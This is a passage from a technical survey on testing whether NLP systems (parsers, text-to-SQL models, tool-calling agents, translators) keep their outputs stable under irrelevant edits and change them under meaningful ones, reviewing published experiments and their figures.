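Qi and colleagues single out SpanOIE as relatively robust because it lost the fewest points. But it also had the fewest to lose, and its proportional loss is typical. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum drop of 23.43 in F1, but that figure is for precision. The largest drop in F1 is 20.37.)

Taking the worst of several scores lowers the result, so the lower scores don't show that the paraphrases were harder than the originals. If the scores in a group are drawn independently from the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the lowest of four will average about 21 points below the mean, which is close to the drops in the table. ROBUST is still useful as a measure of how much a system's accuracy varies within a group.

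Some of that variation may come from the gold records. In an example about a politician named Watson, two of the three sentences have one recorded fact each, while the third has two because it states the election in a separate clause. A system that matched the gold records exactly would therefore vary its output across the three sentences.

### Rewording database questions

Safarzadeh and colleagues tested four language models on 1,000 Spider examples, each with ten paraphrases generated from the gold query. They counted a model's query as correct if it returned the same result as the gold query.

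| Model | Original questions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.5% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 42.5% |

Each model wrote its own paraphrases, so the drops partly reflect how well it paraphrases. The 8B model lost the most, but it may also have written the least faithful questions. A fairer comparison would give every model the same paraphrases.

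The kind of query matters too. On Spider, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell by 27.9 percentage points on questions whose gold query sorts the results, and by 5.2 points on the rest. One possible reason is that the paraphrases left out a detail, such as which column to sort by. On BIRD, a benchmark with larger databases, the same model did slightly better on paraphrases of sorting questions than on the originals. Its accuracy also changed little on FIBEN, a set of financial questions. The large drops on Spider may therefore be due as much to Spider's questions and their paraphrases as to the model.

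Safarzadeh and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps separate the effect of wording from chance. They gave GPT-4o mini each original question ten times, with some randomness, and compared the results with those from ten paraphrases given once each. They estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, with the same counting method that Milletarì and Kundu use for the chance that all k are right.

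| Attempts | Same question repeated | Different paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| 2 | 78.6% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| 10 | 81.3% | 84.6% |

Going from one attempt to ten added 5.3 percentage points when the wording stayed the same and 17.5 points when it varied. The model's results therefore varied much more across paraphrases than across repeated runs. Faulty paraphrases would add to that variation, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from the model.

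### Changing the design of the database

A database can store the same information in many ways. One design might put every account on a video site in a single table, with a column for account type, while another gives creators and viewers separate tables. In *Same Data, Different Schemas*, Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026) generated ten designs for an invented social media company, filled them with the same data and asked 15 questions of each. They repeated the test with an invented retailer.

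The correct query changes with the design, sometimes completely, so comparing canonical forms would be useless. Kanchinadam and colleagues instead compared the results of running the queries. They had no gold queries, but the level of agreement limits how accurate a model can be. If each question has only one right result, all the right results for that question match. When m of the ten results are right, they form m(m − 1)/2 matching pairs out of a possible 45, so m(m − 1) can be at most 90a, where a is the fraction of pairs that match. The limit also holds when m and a are averaged over all the questions.

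| Model family | Agreement, social media | Highest possible accuracy, social media | Agreement, retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6% | 91% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 83% | 82.2% |
| GPT | 43.6% | 68% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 60% | 47.4% |

Several disagreements came from clear mistakes. In one design that kept live streams in the same table as other live content, Claude's query didn't filter by type and returned about 2,000 extra records. Another query, about creators, used a table that held only streamers, who are one type of creator, and returned 1,480 rows instead of 2,843.

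Ambiguous questions may have caused other disagreements. One asks how many clips came from each live stream but doesn't specify whether to list streams that have none. Claude included them under one design and left them out under another. Seven of the 15 questions ask for a top 50 but give no rule for ties, so two correct queries can return different lists. The accuracy limits above do not hold for such questions. The retail questions specify the columns and mostly give a rule for breaking ties, which may help explain the higher agreement. But the retail test also used newer models, so the cause is uncertain.

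Kanchinadam and colleagues generated only one query for each question and design, so the results also include chance variation. DeepSeek answered the same question correctly under one design and incorrectly under another, although the relevant tables had the same structure in both. The researchers attribute this to faulty logic, but repeated runs under either design alone might also have produced both right and wrong answers.

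Disagreement fell considerably when the prompt described the underlying data model and the design choices. For the retailer, the average across the four models fell from about 28% to about 10%.

### Changing the names and descriptions of tools

For tool calls, an irrelevant edit might rename a function without changing what it does. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) includes such edits along with many relevant ones. It tests seven models on 48 tasks with 16 simulated tools, and counts a call as right if it uses the correct tool and arguments and gives the expected result.

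| Kind of edit | Average success | Is the edit irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | |
| New tool names | 93.0% | Mostly |
| More abstract tool descriptions | 92.7% | Mostly |
| Indirect, vague, distracting or contradictory requests | 77.3% | Only some indirect rewording |
| Service failures and unclear error messages | 68.8% | No |
| Damaged, incomplete or conflicting results from the tool | 45.5% | Rarely |

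The bottom rows mostly measure whether a model can recover from bad information, so a changed response may be correct. Reordering the fields in a tool's result would be an irrelevant edit, but deleting one usually isn't.

The more severe edits to tool names and descriptions were also less clearly irrelevant. Mild edits used readable alternative names, while severe ones could use codes that looked like internal identifiers. The next table combines three kinds of edit to the tools: new names, abstract descriptions, and changes that made similar tools harder to tell apart.

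| Model | No edit | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 93.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 100% | 92.4% | 85.4% |

Zheng and colleagues measured correctness, but accuracy after an edit also measures consistency when a model gets every unedited task right. Any wrong call after the edit must then have changed from a right one, so accuracy equals agreement. By this measure, severe edits changed 6.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's calls from right to wrong. The method doesn't work for tasks the model gets wrong before the edit, because the benchmark does not check whether two wrong calls are the same.

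### Rewording general questions

Tests of question answering show most clearly that a model's accuracy can stay steady while its individual answers change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (school maths problems) and MATH-500 (harder maths problems). They turned randomness off and compared each model's answer to the original question with its most common answer across all wordings of that question.

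The table shows three of the results. The accuracy column gives the accuracy of the most common answers minus that of the original answers, in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Change in accuracy | Original and most common answer differ | Answers vary with wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | +0.1 | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | −0.4 | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 0.0 | 23.1% | 39.2% |

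Gains and losses largely cancelled out in these tests, unlike in those on Coarse2Fine. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were generally more consistent.

These figures depend on what counts as a different answer. For the two factual benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong answers counted as the same, but a wrong answer and a refusal did not. Qwen-3 0.6B got almost no SimpleQA question right in any wording, but its original and most common labels still differed for 9.1% of questions. Nearly all of those must be switches between answering wrongly and not answering, which matter to users but differ from switches between right and wrong. For the maths problems, Faghih and colleagues also ran an analysis that treated each wrong number as a separate answer, and they found further variation.

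The paraphrases went through unusually strict checks. A language model had to confirm that both versions asked for the same information, and another program had to find that each implied the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs judged 92% to 98% of them equivalent, depending on the benchmark.

However, even a few bad paraphrases could explain part of the results. On GSM8K, average accuracy across the wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than on the originals for all 13 models, while the accuracy of the most common answer usually fell much less. Occasional faulty paraphrases would produce this pattern, since they lower the average but rarely change the most common answer. So would occasional mistakes by the model on valid paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues found that a stricter check with several judges left their conclusions unchanged, which makes it less likely that faulty paraphrases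 explain all of the results.

They also compared the share of questions a model got right in every wording with the share it got right in at least one, and treated the second figure as an estimate of what the model knows. Adding wordings can widen the gap between the two figures but never narrow it, and one right answer among many attempts may be a lucky guess. The gap is therefore a better measure of instability than of hidden knowledge.

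### Measures of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, include consistency among their measures of how reliable AI agents are. Their outcome consistency score comes from running each task several times without any edit. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, the score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

The overall score is the average across tasks. Two attempts at a task both succeed or both fail with probability p² + (1 − p)², and doubling that probability and subtracting 1 gives the task's score.

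| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 0% | 1 |

The score depends only on whether the agent succeeds or fails each time, so an agent that always fails scores as high as one that always succeeds. That is reasonable for a measure of consistency, but it misses some inconsistent behavior. If an agent should search for newspaper reports from 1872 and instead searches a different wrong year each time, it still gets a perfect score.

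The score also depends on the number of attempts. With five attempts per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time will average 0.2 instead of 0, because its observed success rate is rarely exactly half. Agents therefore need the same number of attempts for their scores to be comparable.

Two further measures, both called trajectory consistency, compare the agent's actions in two runs. One compares how often each type of action occurs. The other counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, divides that count by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. If one run is *search, open, save* and the other is *search, save*, the second measure gives 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A measure based on types of action cannot distinguish a search for 1872 from a search for 1827, so a test of tool calls should also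 compare the arguments.

These measures compare repeated runs of the same unedited task. To measure the effect of edits, Rabanser and colleagues use two ratios. Prompt robustness is the capped ratio of success rates discussed earlier, and environment robustness is the same ratio after changes such as reordered fields, different date formats or renamed parameters. In both ratios, new successes can offset new failures, and neither ratio measures whether the agent's actions stayed the same.

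A tester can fill the gap by applying the sequence measure, with arguments included, both to runs of different versions and to repeated runs of one version, and comparing the results. If sequences are 80% similar within a version and 79% similar between versions, rewording has little effect on what the agent does, and most of the inconsistency comes from chance. If similarity between versions is 50%, the wording has a large effect, even if the success rate is unchanged.

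## Checking that the system still responds to changes that matter

Suppose a parser makes the first word of every sentence the root, attaches every other word to the word before it, and gives all the links the same label. Its output depends only on the number of words, so it passes every test that swaps one word for another. It also passes when the tester deletes the comma from *In 1872, the town elected a new council*. In the original sentence, the parser attaches *the* to the comma. The rule suggested earlier for words left without a head moves *the* to *1872*, which is where the parser attaches it in the shorter sentence. Yet the parser gives none of the eight words in the shorter sentence the right head.

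A tester can catch a parser that doesn't respond to changes that matter by making edits that should change the structure. If the outputs before and after such an edit differ only in the edited words, at least one of them must be wrong. This is also a metamorphic relation, but it requires the outputs to differ rather than match. The tester doesn't need a gold parse, but must know that the edit changes the correct structure. Researchers often call this desired response sensitivity, although Zhou and colleagues used the same word for unwanted changes after rewording.

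### Contrast sets for a syntactic parser

A contrast set is a group of slightly edited inputs whose correct outputs differ. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) built such sets for ten tasks, including dependency parsing. One of their parsing examples is *The clerics demanded talks with local US commanders*. The clerics want to talk with the commanders, so *commanders* attaches to *talks*. In the edited version, *The clerics demanded talks with great urgency*, the last phrase describes the demand, so *urgency* attaches to *demanded*. The two sentences are identical up to and including *with*, and only the meaning of the final noun phrase shows which attachment is right.

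Gardner and colleagues searched four English treebanks for sentences in which a prepositional phrase could attach to either a noun or a verb. One annotator rewrote the noun phrase after the preposition so that the other attachment became correct, then updated the gold parse. This produced 150 pairs, 75 in each direction. Each pair took 10 to 15 minutes, partly because few sentences could be altered this way and still sound natural. The annotator chose the edits without using a parser, since using one could have tailored the pairs to that parser's weaknesses.

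The parser scored every possible head for each word and represented words with ELMo, a language model from 2018. It got the target attachment right in 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones, but in both versions of only 17.3% of the pairs. These percentages imply the following counts:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both versions right | 26 |
| Only the original right | 71 |
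| Only the edited version right | 43 |
| Neither right | 10 |

Tossing a coin to choose between the noun and the verb would get both versions right in about 25% of pairs, so the parser did worse than chance. A parser that always chose the verb would get half the sentences right but never both sentences in a pair, so the score for pairs is more revealing than accuracy on individual sentences.

Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser can almost never change its attachment to suit the phrase, and instead attaches *with* by default to either *demanded* or *talks*. The counts support a slightly weaker claim. If the parser only ever chose between the noun and the verb, it kept the same attachment in 114 pairs (76%) and changed it in 36, including 10 in the wrong direction. Some failures may also come from a mistake in the link between *with* and its noun, because the score checks the word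 two links above the preposition.

The edited sentences might also be harder for people. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of the ten tasks and usually did nearly as well on the edited inputs as on the originals, but they did not test themselves on parsing.

This is a 2020 result, and no one appears to have published scores for a current parser on these pairs. The closest later evidence is in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*. In tests from spring 2025 on 20 sentences with an ambiguous prepositional phrase, GPT-4 chose the right attachment in 19 and the Stanford parser in 10. GPT-4 had to decide only where one phrase attached, not build a tree, and the sentences were apparently not contrast pairs. GPT-4 was right 95% of the time when the researchers pointed it to the phrase, but did no better than chance when they asked for a general critique of a parse.

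### Contrast sets for database questions

Current language models do much better on contrast sets for database queries. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, built 204 pairs of requests that differ in one phrase and need different queries. In one pair, the first request asks for the average of the films' daily rental prices, and the second asks for the average rental price divided by the average rental period. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the first gives ($3 + $1)/2 = $2.00 and the second gives $6/4 = $1.50.

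A program checked that the two correct queries in each contrast pair return different results on the actual database. If both returned the same rows, scoring the pair by its results could not show whether the parser had responded to the change.

Xu and colleagues tested four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which answered 80% to 98% of these requests correctly. When the models could explore the database first, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 396 of the 408 requests right and GPT-6 Sol got 395. Even if every error fell in a different pair, these two models each got both requests right in at least 191 of the 204 pairs (94%). The task is easier than Gardner and colleagues' in one respect, because the changed phrase states the required calculation, while in their task the parser had to infer the attachment from the meaning of a noun.

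The models were less responsive when the request omitted the phrase specifying which calculation to use. A request for the "average rental price per day" could mean either calculation, and the prompt told the models to supply a query for any other reasonable interpretation. Even when a model had answered both specific requests correctly, it returned both queries for the ambiguous request only 15% to 58% of the time, depending on the model.

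### Unchanged translations

Contrast sets made by hand are expensive. In 2020, Gupta, He and colleagues, in *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance*, automated a similar test for translation. Sentences with different meanings should not have the same translation, and they call a violation of this rule pathological invariance. Their method has four steps:

1. Replace one word with another that BERT suggests for the same place, or delete a word or phrase.
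2. Discard edits that probably keep the meaning, such as synonyms, and replacements that change the sentence's grammatical structure.
3. Translate the original and the edited sentence.
4. Flag the pair if the translations are identical.

In one news sentence, a crisis had become "a near system wide meltdown". Replacing *meltdown* with *development* did not change Google's Hindi translation. Both translations referred to "a nearby system", so the test also revealed an error in the translation of the original sentence.

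Gupta and colleagues started from 200 English sentences and translated them into Hindi and Chinese. They found 308 wrong translations by Google Translate and 223 by Bing Microsoft Translator. Two of the authors checked every flagged pair separately, then discussed their labels until they agreed. Both services have changed since 2020, so the counts are weak evidence of their current quality.

Word replacement alone produced about 24,000 edited sentences, and two services each translated them into two languages. The original and edited sentences had identical translations in only 799 pairs, fewer than 1% of those tested, and 452 of these (56.6%) were real failures. The method flags only identical translations, so it misses cases in which the service ignores the changed word but alters something else.

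Many of the false alarms came from edits that barely changed the meaning, such as replacing *aimed at* with *posed at* in a sentence about cyber threats. This is the opposite of a consistency test, where edits that change the meaning cause false alarms. Others came from broken sentences. When the method deleted *important* from "crucially important", the Hindi translation still included the word, which was a sensible guess.

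The two kinds of test find largely different errors. For Chinese, Gupta and colleagues also ran two tools that check whether similar sentences have similar translations, including the one by He, Meister and Su described earlier. Those tools found only 36 of the 431 wrong translations that the new method found.

The method carries over easily to semantic parsers. If *mayor* replaces *council* in a database question and the parser produces the same query, that query is almost certainly wrong. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues went further with systems that answer questions about a text. They searched for changes to a question's meaning that left the system's answer the same but raised its confidence.

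Tests of syntactic parsers need more carefully chosen edits, because most changes of meaning don't change the tree. A tester could replace *elected* with *became*, as in the earlier example, or use pairs like those of Gardner and colleagues.

### A pattern matcher with a high consistency score

In *GLARE*, Vasu and Mangannavar (2026) present a system that turns questions about an image classifier's decisions into database queries. They fine-tuned a language model, Gemma 2 9B, on 50,000 generated examples. Their baseline used hand-written patterns to look for certain words and fill in a ready-made query. To measure consistency, they paraphrased each question twice, once with synonyms and once with extra words, and checked whether the results stayed identical.

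| Measure | Fine-tuned model | Pattern matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Same result after a paraphrase | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| Right result, original questions | 95.2% | 74.4% |
| Right result, synonyms | 89.3% | 72.0% |
| Right result, spelling errors | 79.6% | 48.7% |
| Right result, grammatical errors | 67.9% | 84.3% |

The pattern matcher would score slightly higher if judged on consistency alone, although it got a quarter of the original questions wrong. It correctly answered only 8% of the questions about combinations of objects.

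Vasu and Mangannavar point out that the pattern matcher ignores sentence structure, so rearranging a sentence cannot change its output. They call this "deafness to syntax" and consider the comparison uninformative. But the same objection applies to the trained model, because its 94.1% does not show that it uses sentence structure either. The difference in accuracy is better evidence. A more direct test would use contrast pairs, such as questions about images with *a bed and a wall* and images with *a bed or a wall*.

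Other results show that the trained model can miss differences that matter. Some test questions needed SQL features that were absent from its training data, such as ranking rows within groups. On 79 such questions of six types, the model got none right, but 78 of its queries ran without an error. Vasu and Mangannavar explain that the model falls back on the closest query template it learned, which they call "graceful degradation". This may be worse for a user than an error message, because the system gives a plausible answer to a different question.

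### Reporting the two rates together

The relevant and irrelevant edits should be as alike as possible, or a system might tell them apart by size alone. In the earlier sentence about the mayor who watched the crowd with binoculars, replacing *binoculars* with *telescopes* should leave the tree unchanged, but replacing it with *banners* should change the tree. Both edits swap one plural noun for another. The table shows how four invented parsers might perform on many such sentences.

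| Parser | Unchanged after irrelevant edits | Changed after relevant edits | Both versions right, relevant edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 90% | 84% |
| B | 99% | 8% | 5% |
| C | 60% | 92% | 50% |
| D | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Parser A responds mostly to the edits that matter. Parser B has the best consistency score but hardly responds to any edits, like the parser that attaches each word to the one before it. Parser C responds to the important edits but also to many irrelevant ones, so its developer should find out which ones those are. Parser D changes its output after 40% of relevant edits and 40% of irrelevant ones, so a change in its output doesn't show that the edit mattered.

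Subtracting the rate of unwanted changes from the rate of wanted ones gives 86 points for A, 7 for B, 52 for C and 0 for D. A parser that never changes its output scores 0, and so does one that returns a new random tree every time. This difference is a useful check but should not replace the two rates. A parser that keeps its output the same for 99% of irrelevant edits and changes it for 50% of relevant ones scores 49. A parser for which those rates are 60% and 89% also scores 49, but it needs different repairs.

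Only the last column of the table requires gold parses, but they are worth the effort because a parser can respond to a relevant edit by changing from one wrong tree to another. With a language model, the tester also needs to run the unedited input several times, since random variation lowers the first rate and raises the second.

Some benchmarks measure consistency under irrelevant changes separately from sensitivity to changes that matter. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading-comprehension test, has one subset that tests whether answers change when the question is reworded and another that tests whether systems are misled by a passage resembling the question. The baseline models lost much more accuracy on the misleading passages. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models that return a score, instead of a structure, for how well a caption matches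 an image. It reports the average change in the score after a paraphrase and the share of contradictory captions that score lower than the original, where chance is 50%.

### Whether training for consistency lowers sensitivity

The concern began with image classifiers. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers mathematically guaranteed to give the same output after any sufficiently small change to an image. They found changes within the guaranteed range that made people label the image differently. Because the classifier gives both images the same label, it must be wrong about at least one of them.

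In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested for the same effect in language. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then attacked the models with two kinds of word replacement. The synonym attack succeeded if replacing words with synonyms changed a correct answer, and the antonym attack succeeded if replacing a word with its opposite left the answer unchanged.

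The table compares ordinary training with three alternatives. SAFER randomly replaces words with near-synonyms during training. A2T adds edited sentences that cause the model to make errors. Chen and colleagues' balanced method trains the model to represent synonym edits as similar to the original and antonym edits as different.

| Training | BERT, synonym attack | BERT, antonym attack | RoBERTa, synonym attack | RoBERTa, antonym attack |
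|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER made both models much more consistent but less sensitive. A2T improved consistency less but barely reduced sensitivity, and the balanced method improved both consistency and sensitivity. Accuracy on the unedited sentences always stayed within about 1.6 percentage points of ordinary training, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have shown these differences.

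Invalid edits may be part of the reason SAFER makes models less sensitive to changes in meaning. Chen and colleagues chose its synonyms by finding words with similar numerical representations, and such methods often place opposites close together because they occur in similar contexts. If some of the supposed synonyms were really antonyms, SAFER trained the models to ignore the changes that the antonym attack makes. Some of the antonym attack's edits are also invalid, because replacing a word with its opposite does not always change the right answer.

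Having too few relevant edits in the training data may matter as much as having too many irrelevant ones. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (2020) found that reading-comprehension models can learn to handle small changes of meaning, but that the usual training sets contain too few challenging examples. Gupta and colleagues corrected 26 wrong translations that their test had found in their own model's output, then trained the model further on the corrected versions. The model then translated all 26 sentences correctly, with no loss of general quality, but this does not show that it became more sensitive to changes in other sentences.

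No comparable experiment seems to exist for syntactic parsers. The nearest evidence comes from the parser that Søgaard and colleagues trained to ignore dots and commas. It did slightly worse than the standard version on normal text, perhaps partly because it cannot use a comma to rule out readings such as the 1,872 towns in the earlier example. Replacing every numeral with a fixed token would have a similar drawback. In the earlier sentence about the grandmother and the fire, the parser could no longer use the year to work out which event it dates.

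## Finding the cause of inconsistency and repairing it

Most syntactic parsing systems divide the text into sentences and words, tag each word, and then choose heads and relations. Each step uses the results of earlier ones, so one misplaced sentence boundary can change every tag and attachment after it. When the outputs in a batch differ, the tester should look for the first step where they differ.

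| Pattern in the results | Likely cause | Test to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions have different numbers of sentences or words | Segmentation or tokenisation | Supply the original's boundaries and parse again |
| Boundaries match but tags differ | Tagging | Supply the original's tags and parse again |
| Boundaries and tags match, and the parser alternates between two heads with similar scores | A near-tie | Train copies with other seeds and see whether they disagree about the same word |
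| Boundaries and tags match, and the same years cause changes in many sentences | Skewed training data | Retrain on a more even spread of years |
| A language model's query changes when its prompt contains different examples | Conflicting examples | Use the same examples for the whole batch |

If the trees match once the parser uses the original sentence's tags, the tagger caused the inconsistency. If they still differ, the attachments are at least part of the problem. This is probably true of the sentence with ten trees, because all the listed trees had the same tags and features.

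### Tagging errors

In *Another Dead End for Morphological Tags?*, Muñoz-Ortiz and Vilares (2023) measured how much wrong tags can harm parsing. They tested three kinds of parser on treebanks in 14 languages, misspelling up to 100% of the content words. Some versions of each parser read only the words, while others also read tags predicted by a separate program. To isolate the effect of tagging errors, they repeated the test with tags predicted from the correctly spelled text.

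The table shows the average LAS with every content word misspelled. The graph-based parser scores all possible links and finds the best tree. The transition-based parser builds the tree from left to right. The sequence-labelling parser gives each word a code, and a program rebuilds the tree from these codes.

| Parser | Correct text | Misspelled text | Misspelled text, tags from correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
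| Graph-based, words only | 79.4 | 70.6 | |
| Graph-based, with tags | 77.4 | 59.2 | 72.5 |
| Transition-based, words only | 75.7 | 67.0 | |
| Transition-based, with tags | 74.9 | 61.7 | 71.7 |
| Sequence-labelling, words only | 68.3 | 52.9 | |
| Sequence-labelling, with tags | 69.0 | 52.3 | 64.4 |

Giving the three parsers tags from the correct text recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy for each. Some of that recovery came from the extra information in a correct tag, which helps the parser with a word it cannot recognise. A simpler repair is to leave the tags out. The graph-based parser did better without them even on correct text.

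These results measure accuracy, and swapping one year for another should affect a tagger much less than misspelling every content word. But the same comparison works for any edit that leaves the correct tags unchanged.

### Near-ties

When two possible heads for a word have almost equal scores, a slight edit can change which one the parser chooses. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) provides evidence from a related task, in which a language model judges answers to prompts and a margin measures how strongly the model prefers one side. Rerunning the unchanged test altered the verdict on 43% of prompts with a margin of zero, but on only 4% to 6% of those with the two largest margins. Changing the judge's instructions also had the most effect on prompts with small margins.

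A tester can check a parser for near-ties by comparing the scores of a word's two best heads. If the scores are not available, the tester can instead train several copies of the parser with different seeds and compare the heads they choose. *Distilling an Ensemble of Greedy Dependency Parsers into One MST Parser* (2016) uses the share of copies that choose a head as an estimate of its probability, and suggests that disagreement marks difficult or ambiguous attachments.

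Low confidence explains less about long outputs. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested whether a language model's low confidence could identify the questions that it answered correctly but its successor answered wrongly. Across five updates, this method scored 0.74 to 0.84 on a set of multiple-choice questions but only 0.44 to 0.64 on a small set of programming tasks, with 0.5 being chance. One wrong step can spoil a program, query or tree, so the tester should look at the scores for the step that changed rather than an average over the whole output.

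### Skewed training data and conflicting examples

Kalpakchi and Boye suspect that treebanks contain a surplus of years from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. If that surplus causes the inconsistency, trees should change less often, across many sentences, when the replacement years come from those centuries. They did not break their results down by century.

In their list for the sentence with ten trees, the groups are irregular, but nearby numbers often share a tree. The 13 listed numbers from 1721 to 1883 fall into only three of the ten groups. This is a small clue to the cause. Skewed data could produce this pattern, but so could a parser that reads numbers digit by digit, because nearby years usually start with the same digits.

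An edit can also affect a language model's output by changing which examples appear in its prompt. *Know Your Context Bank* (2026) tests examples that follow different conventions, such as counting accounts with COUNT(id) or with COUNT(DISTINCT id), which counts each account only once. With randomness turned off, Gemini-3.8-Flash answered 66.7% of 120 database questions correctly when the examples followed the same convention as the gold query, and 53.3% when they followed the other one. Of the 20 questions whose result changed, 18 were correct only when the conventions matched.

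### Retraining with more numbers

Kalpakchi and Boye tried to repair the inconsistency by retraining. They drew 20 numbers that were not among the 50 in the test. For each sentence with a four-digit number, they added 20 edited versions to the training and development sets, then retrained the whole system, from the sentence splitter to the parser. The table shows the share of test versions that each system parsed completely correctly.

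| Language | Training sentences, before | After | Development sentences, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24.1% | 99.6% | 7.1% | 0% |
| Swedish | 66.7% | 92.7% | 18.2% | 40.0% |
| Russian | 25.5% | 69.9% | 19.2% | 18.4% |
| Ukrainian | 24.1% | 99.0% | 7.1% | 9.2% |

The large gains on training sentences probably come from memorisation, since the new training data contained 21 nearly identical versions of each sentence. Kalpakchi and Boye also suspect overfitting and suggest that 20 versions may be too many. The gain on the Swedish development set comes from one extra sentence out of five.

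They say that the consistency of errors was "either better or on par" after retraining. Their tables support this for the training sentences but not for the largest development set. For batches whose original sentence the parser got wrong, the next table shows how many had the same error throughout.

| Language | Training sentences, before | After | Development sentences, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
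| English | 101 of 170 | No wrong originals | 4 of 13 | 4 of 14 |
| Swedish | 16 of 30 | 7 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Russian | 860 of 1,035 | 369 of 426 | 173 of 212 | 149 of 217 |
| Ukrainian | 52 of 75 | 1 of 1 | 11 of 26 | 13 of 26 |

For the Russian development sentences, the share fell from 82% to 69%. When the batches that were right throughout are included, all the trees matched in 221 of 265 batches before retraining and in 193 afterwards. The other development sets are too small to show a change.

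Retraining brought some improvements. The largest number of clusters in a batch fell from ten to four, and the system wrongly split 13 edited versions into several sentences, down from 44.

Kalpakchi and Boye compared their retrained systems only with Stanza's ready-made ones, not with one retrained on the ordinary treebanks. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of any gain or loss came from the added numbers.

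Retraining on edited sentences can help with new sentences if the edits are more varied. Wang and colleagues attacked every sentence in their training set and added the edited versions to the set. For their graph-based parser with RoBERTa, the success rate of attacks on separate test sentences then fell from 46% to 30%, while LAS on unedited text fell only from 95.4 to 95.3. But the test used the same kind of attack as the training, so the result may not extend to other edits.

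### Replacing every number with one token

In a second experiment, Kalpakchi and Boye replaced each four-digit number with the token NNNN and retrained the system. This made all 50 versions of a sentence identical, so the parser had to return the same tree for each.

Accuracy did not reliably improve. On the training sentences, the share of completely correct trees rose from 23.8% to 36.7% for English but fell by 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points for the other three languages. On the development sets, the share rose from 20.0% to 21.9% for Russian, increased by one sentence for Swedish, and did not change for English or Ukrainian.

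This shows that a system can meet the consistency criterion perfectly without parsing any better. The result still helps anyone who writes rules for the trees, but the tester can no longer learn how the parser handles sentences with numbers by swapping years, and needs other edits. The parser trained without punctuation became insensitive to commas in the same way.

The replacement's search pattern misses years followed by a comma, so those years would stay in the text and could still affect the tree. In Russian, replacing a quantity with NNNN also hides its last digit, which can determine the correct relation label.

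### Errors that appear when the model changes

Retraining can also break parses that used to be right. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, measured this with the negative flip rate, introduced earlier, and the negative flip impact, which is the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips. If the second letter of each of the five cases stands for the old model's output and the third for the new model's, the two scores are:

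negative flip rate = aab

negative flip impact = aab / (aab + abb + abc)

Sheng and Lu define "negative flip rate" as aab / (aaa + aab), so their rates are not comparable with those of Cai and colleagues.

Retraining a parser with a new random seed was enough to cause flips, where a word's head goes from right to wrong. Cai and colleagues trained copies of a graph-based parser on EWT that differed only in their seed. Each copy gave about 92% of words the right head, but on average 1.55% of all words were right in the old copy and wrong in the new one. These flips made up 19% of the new copy's errors. Replacing the graph-based parser with a transition-based one raised the share of sentences with every head right by about two percentage points, yet 2.1% of words went from right to wrong. Anyone who retrains a parser to make it more consistent should therefore also train a few ordinary copies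 with different seeds, to see how much the output changes because of the seed alone.

To reduce flips, Cai and colleagues proposed backward-congruent re-ranking. The new model produces ten candidate outputs, with random parts of its network switched off each time, and the system returns the one that the old model scores highest. The table shows the negative flip rate for whole outputs. In the first two rows, an output counts as right if every word has the right head.

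| Update | No repair | Five new models combined | Re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based parser, new seed | 3.7% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Graph-based to transition-based parser | 3.7% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
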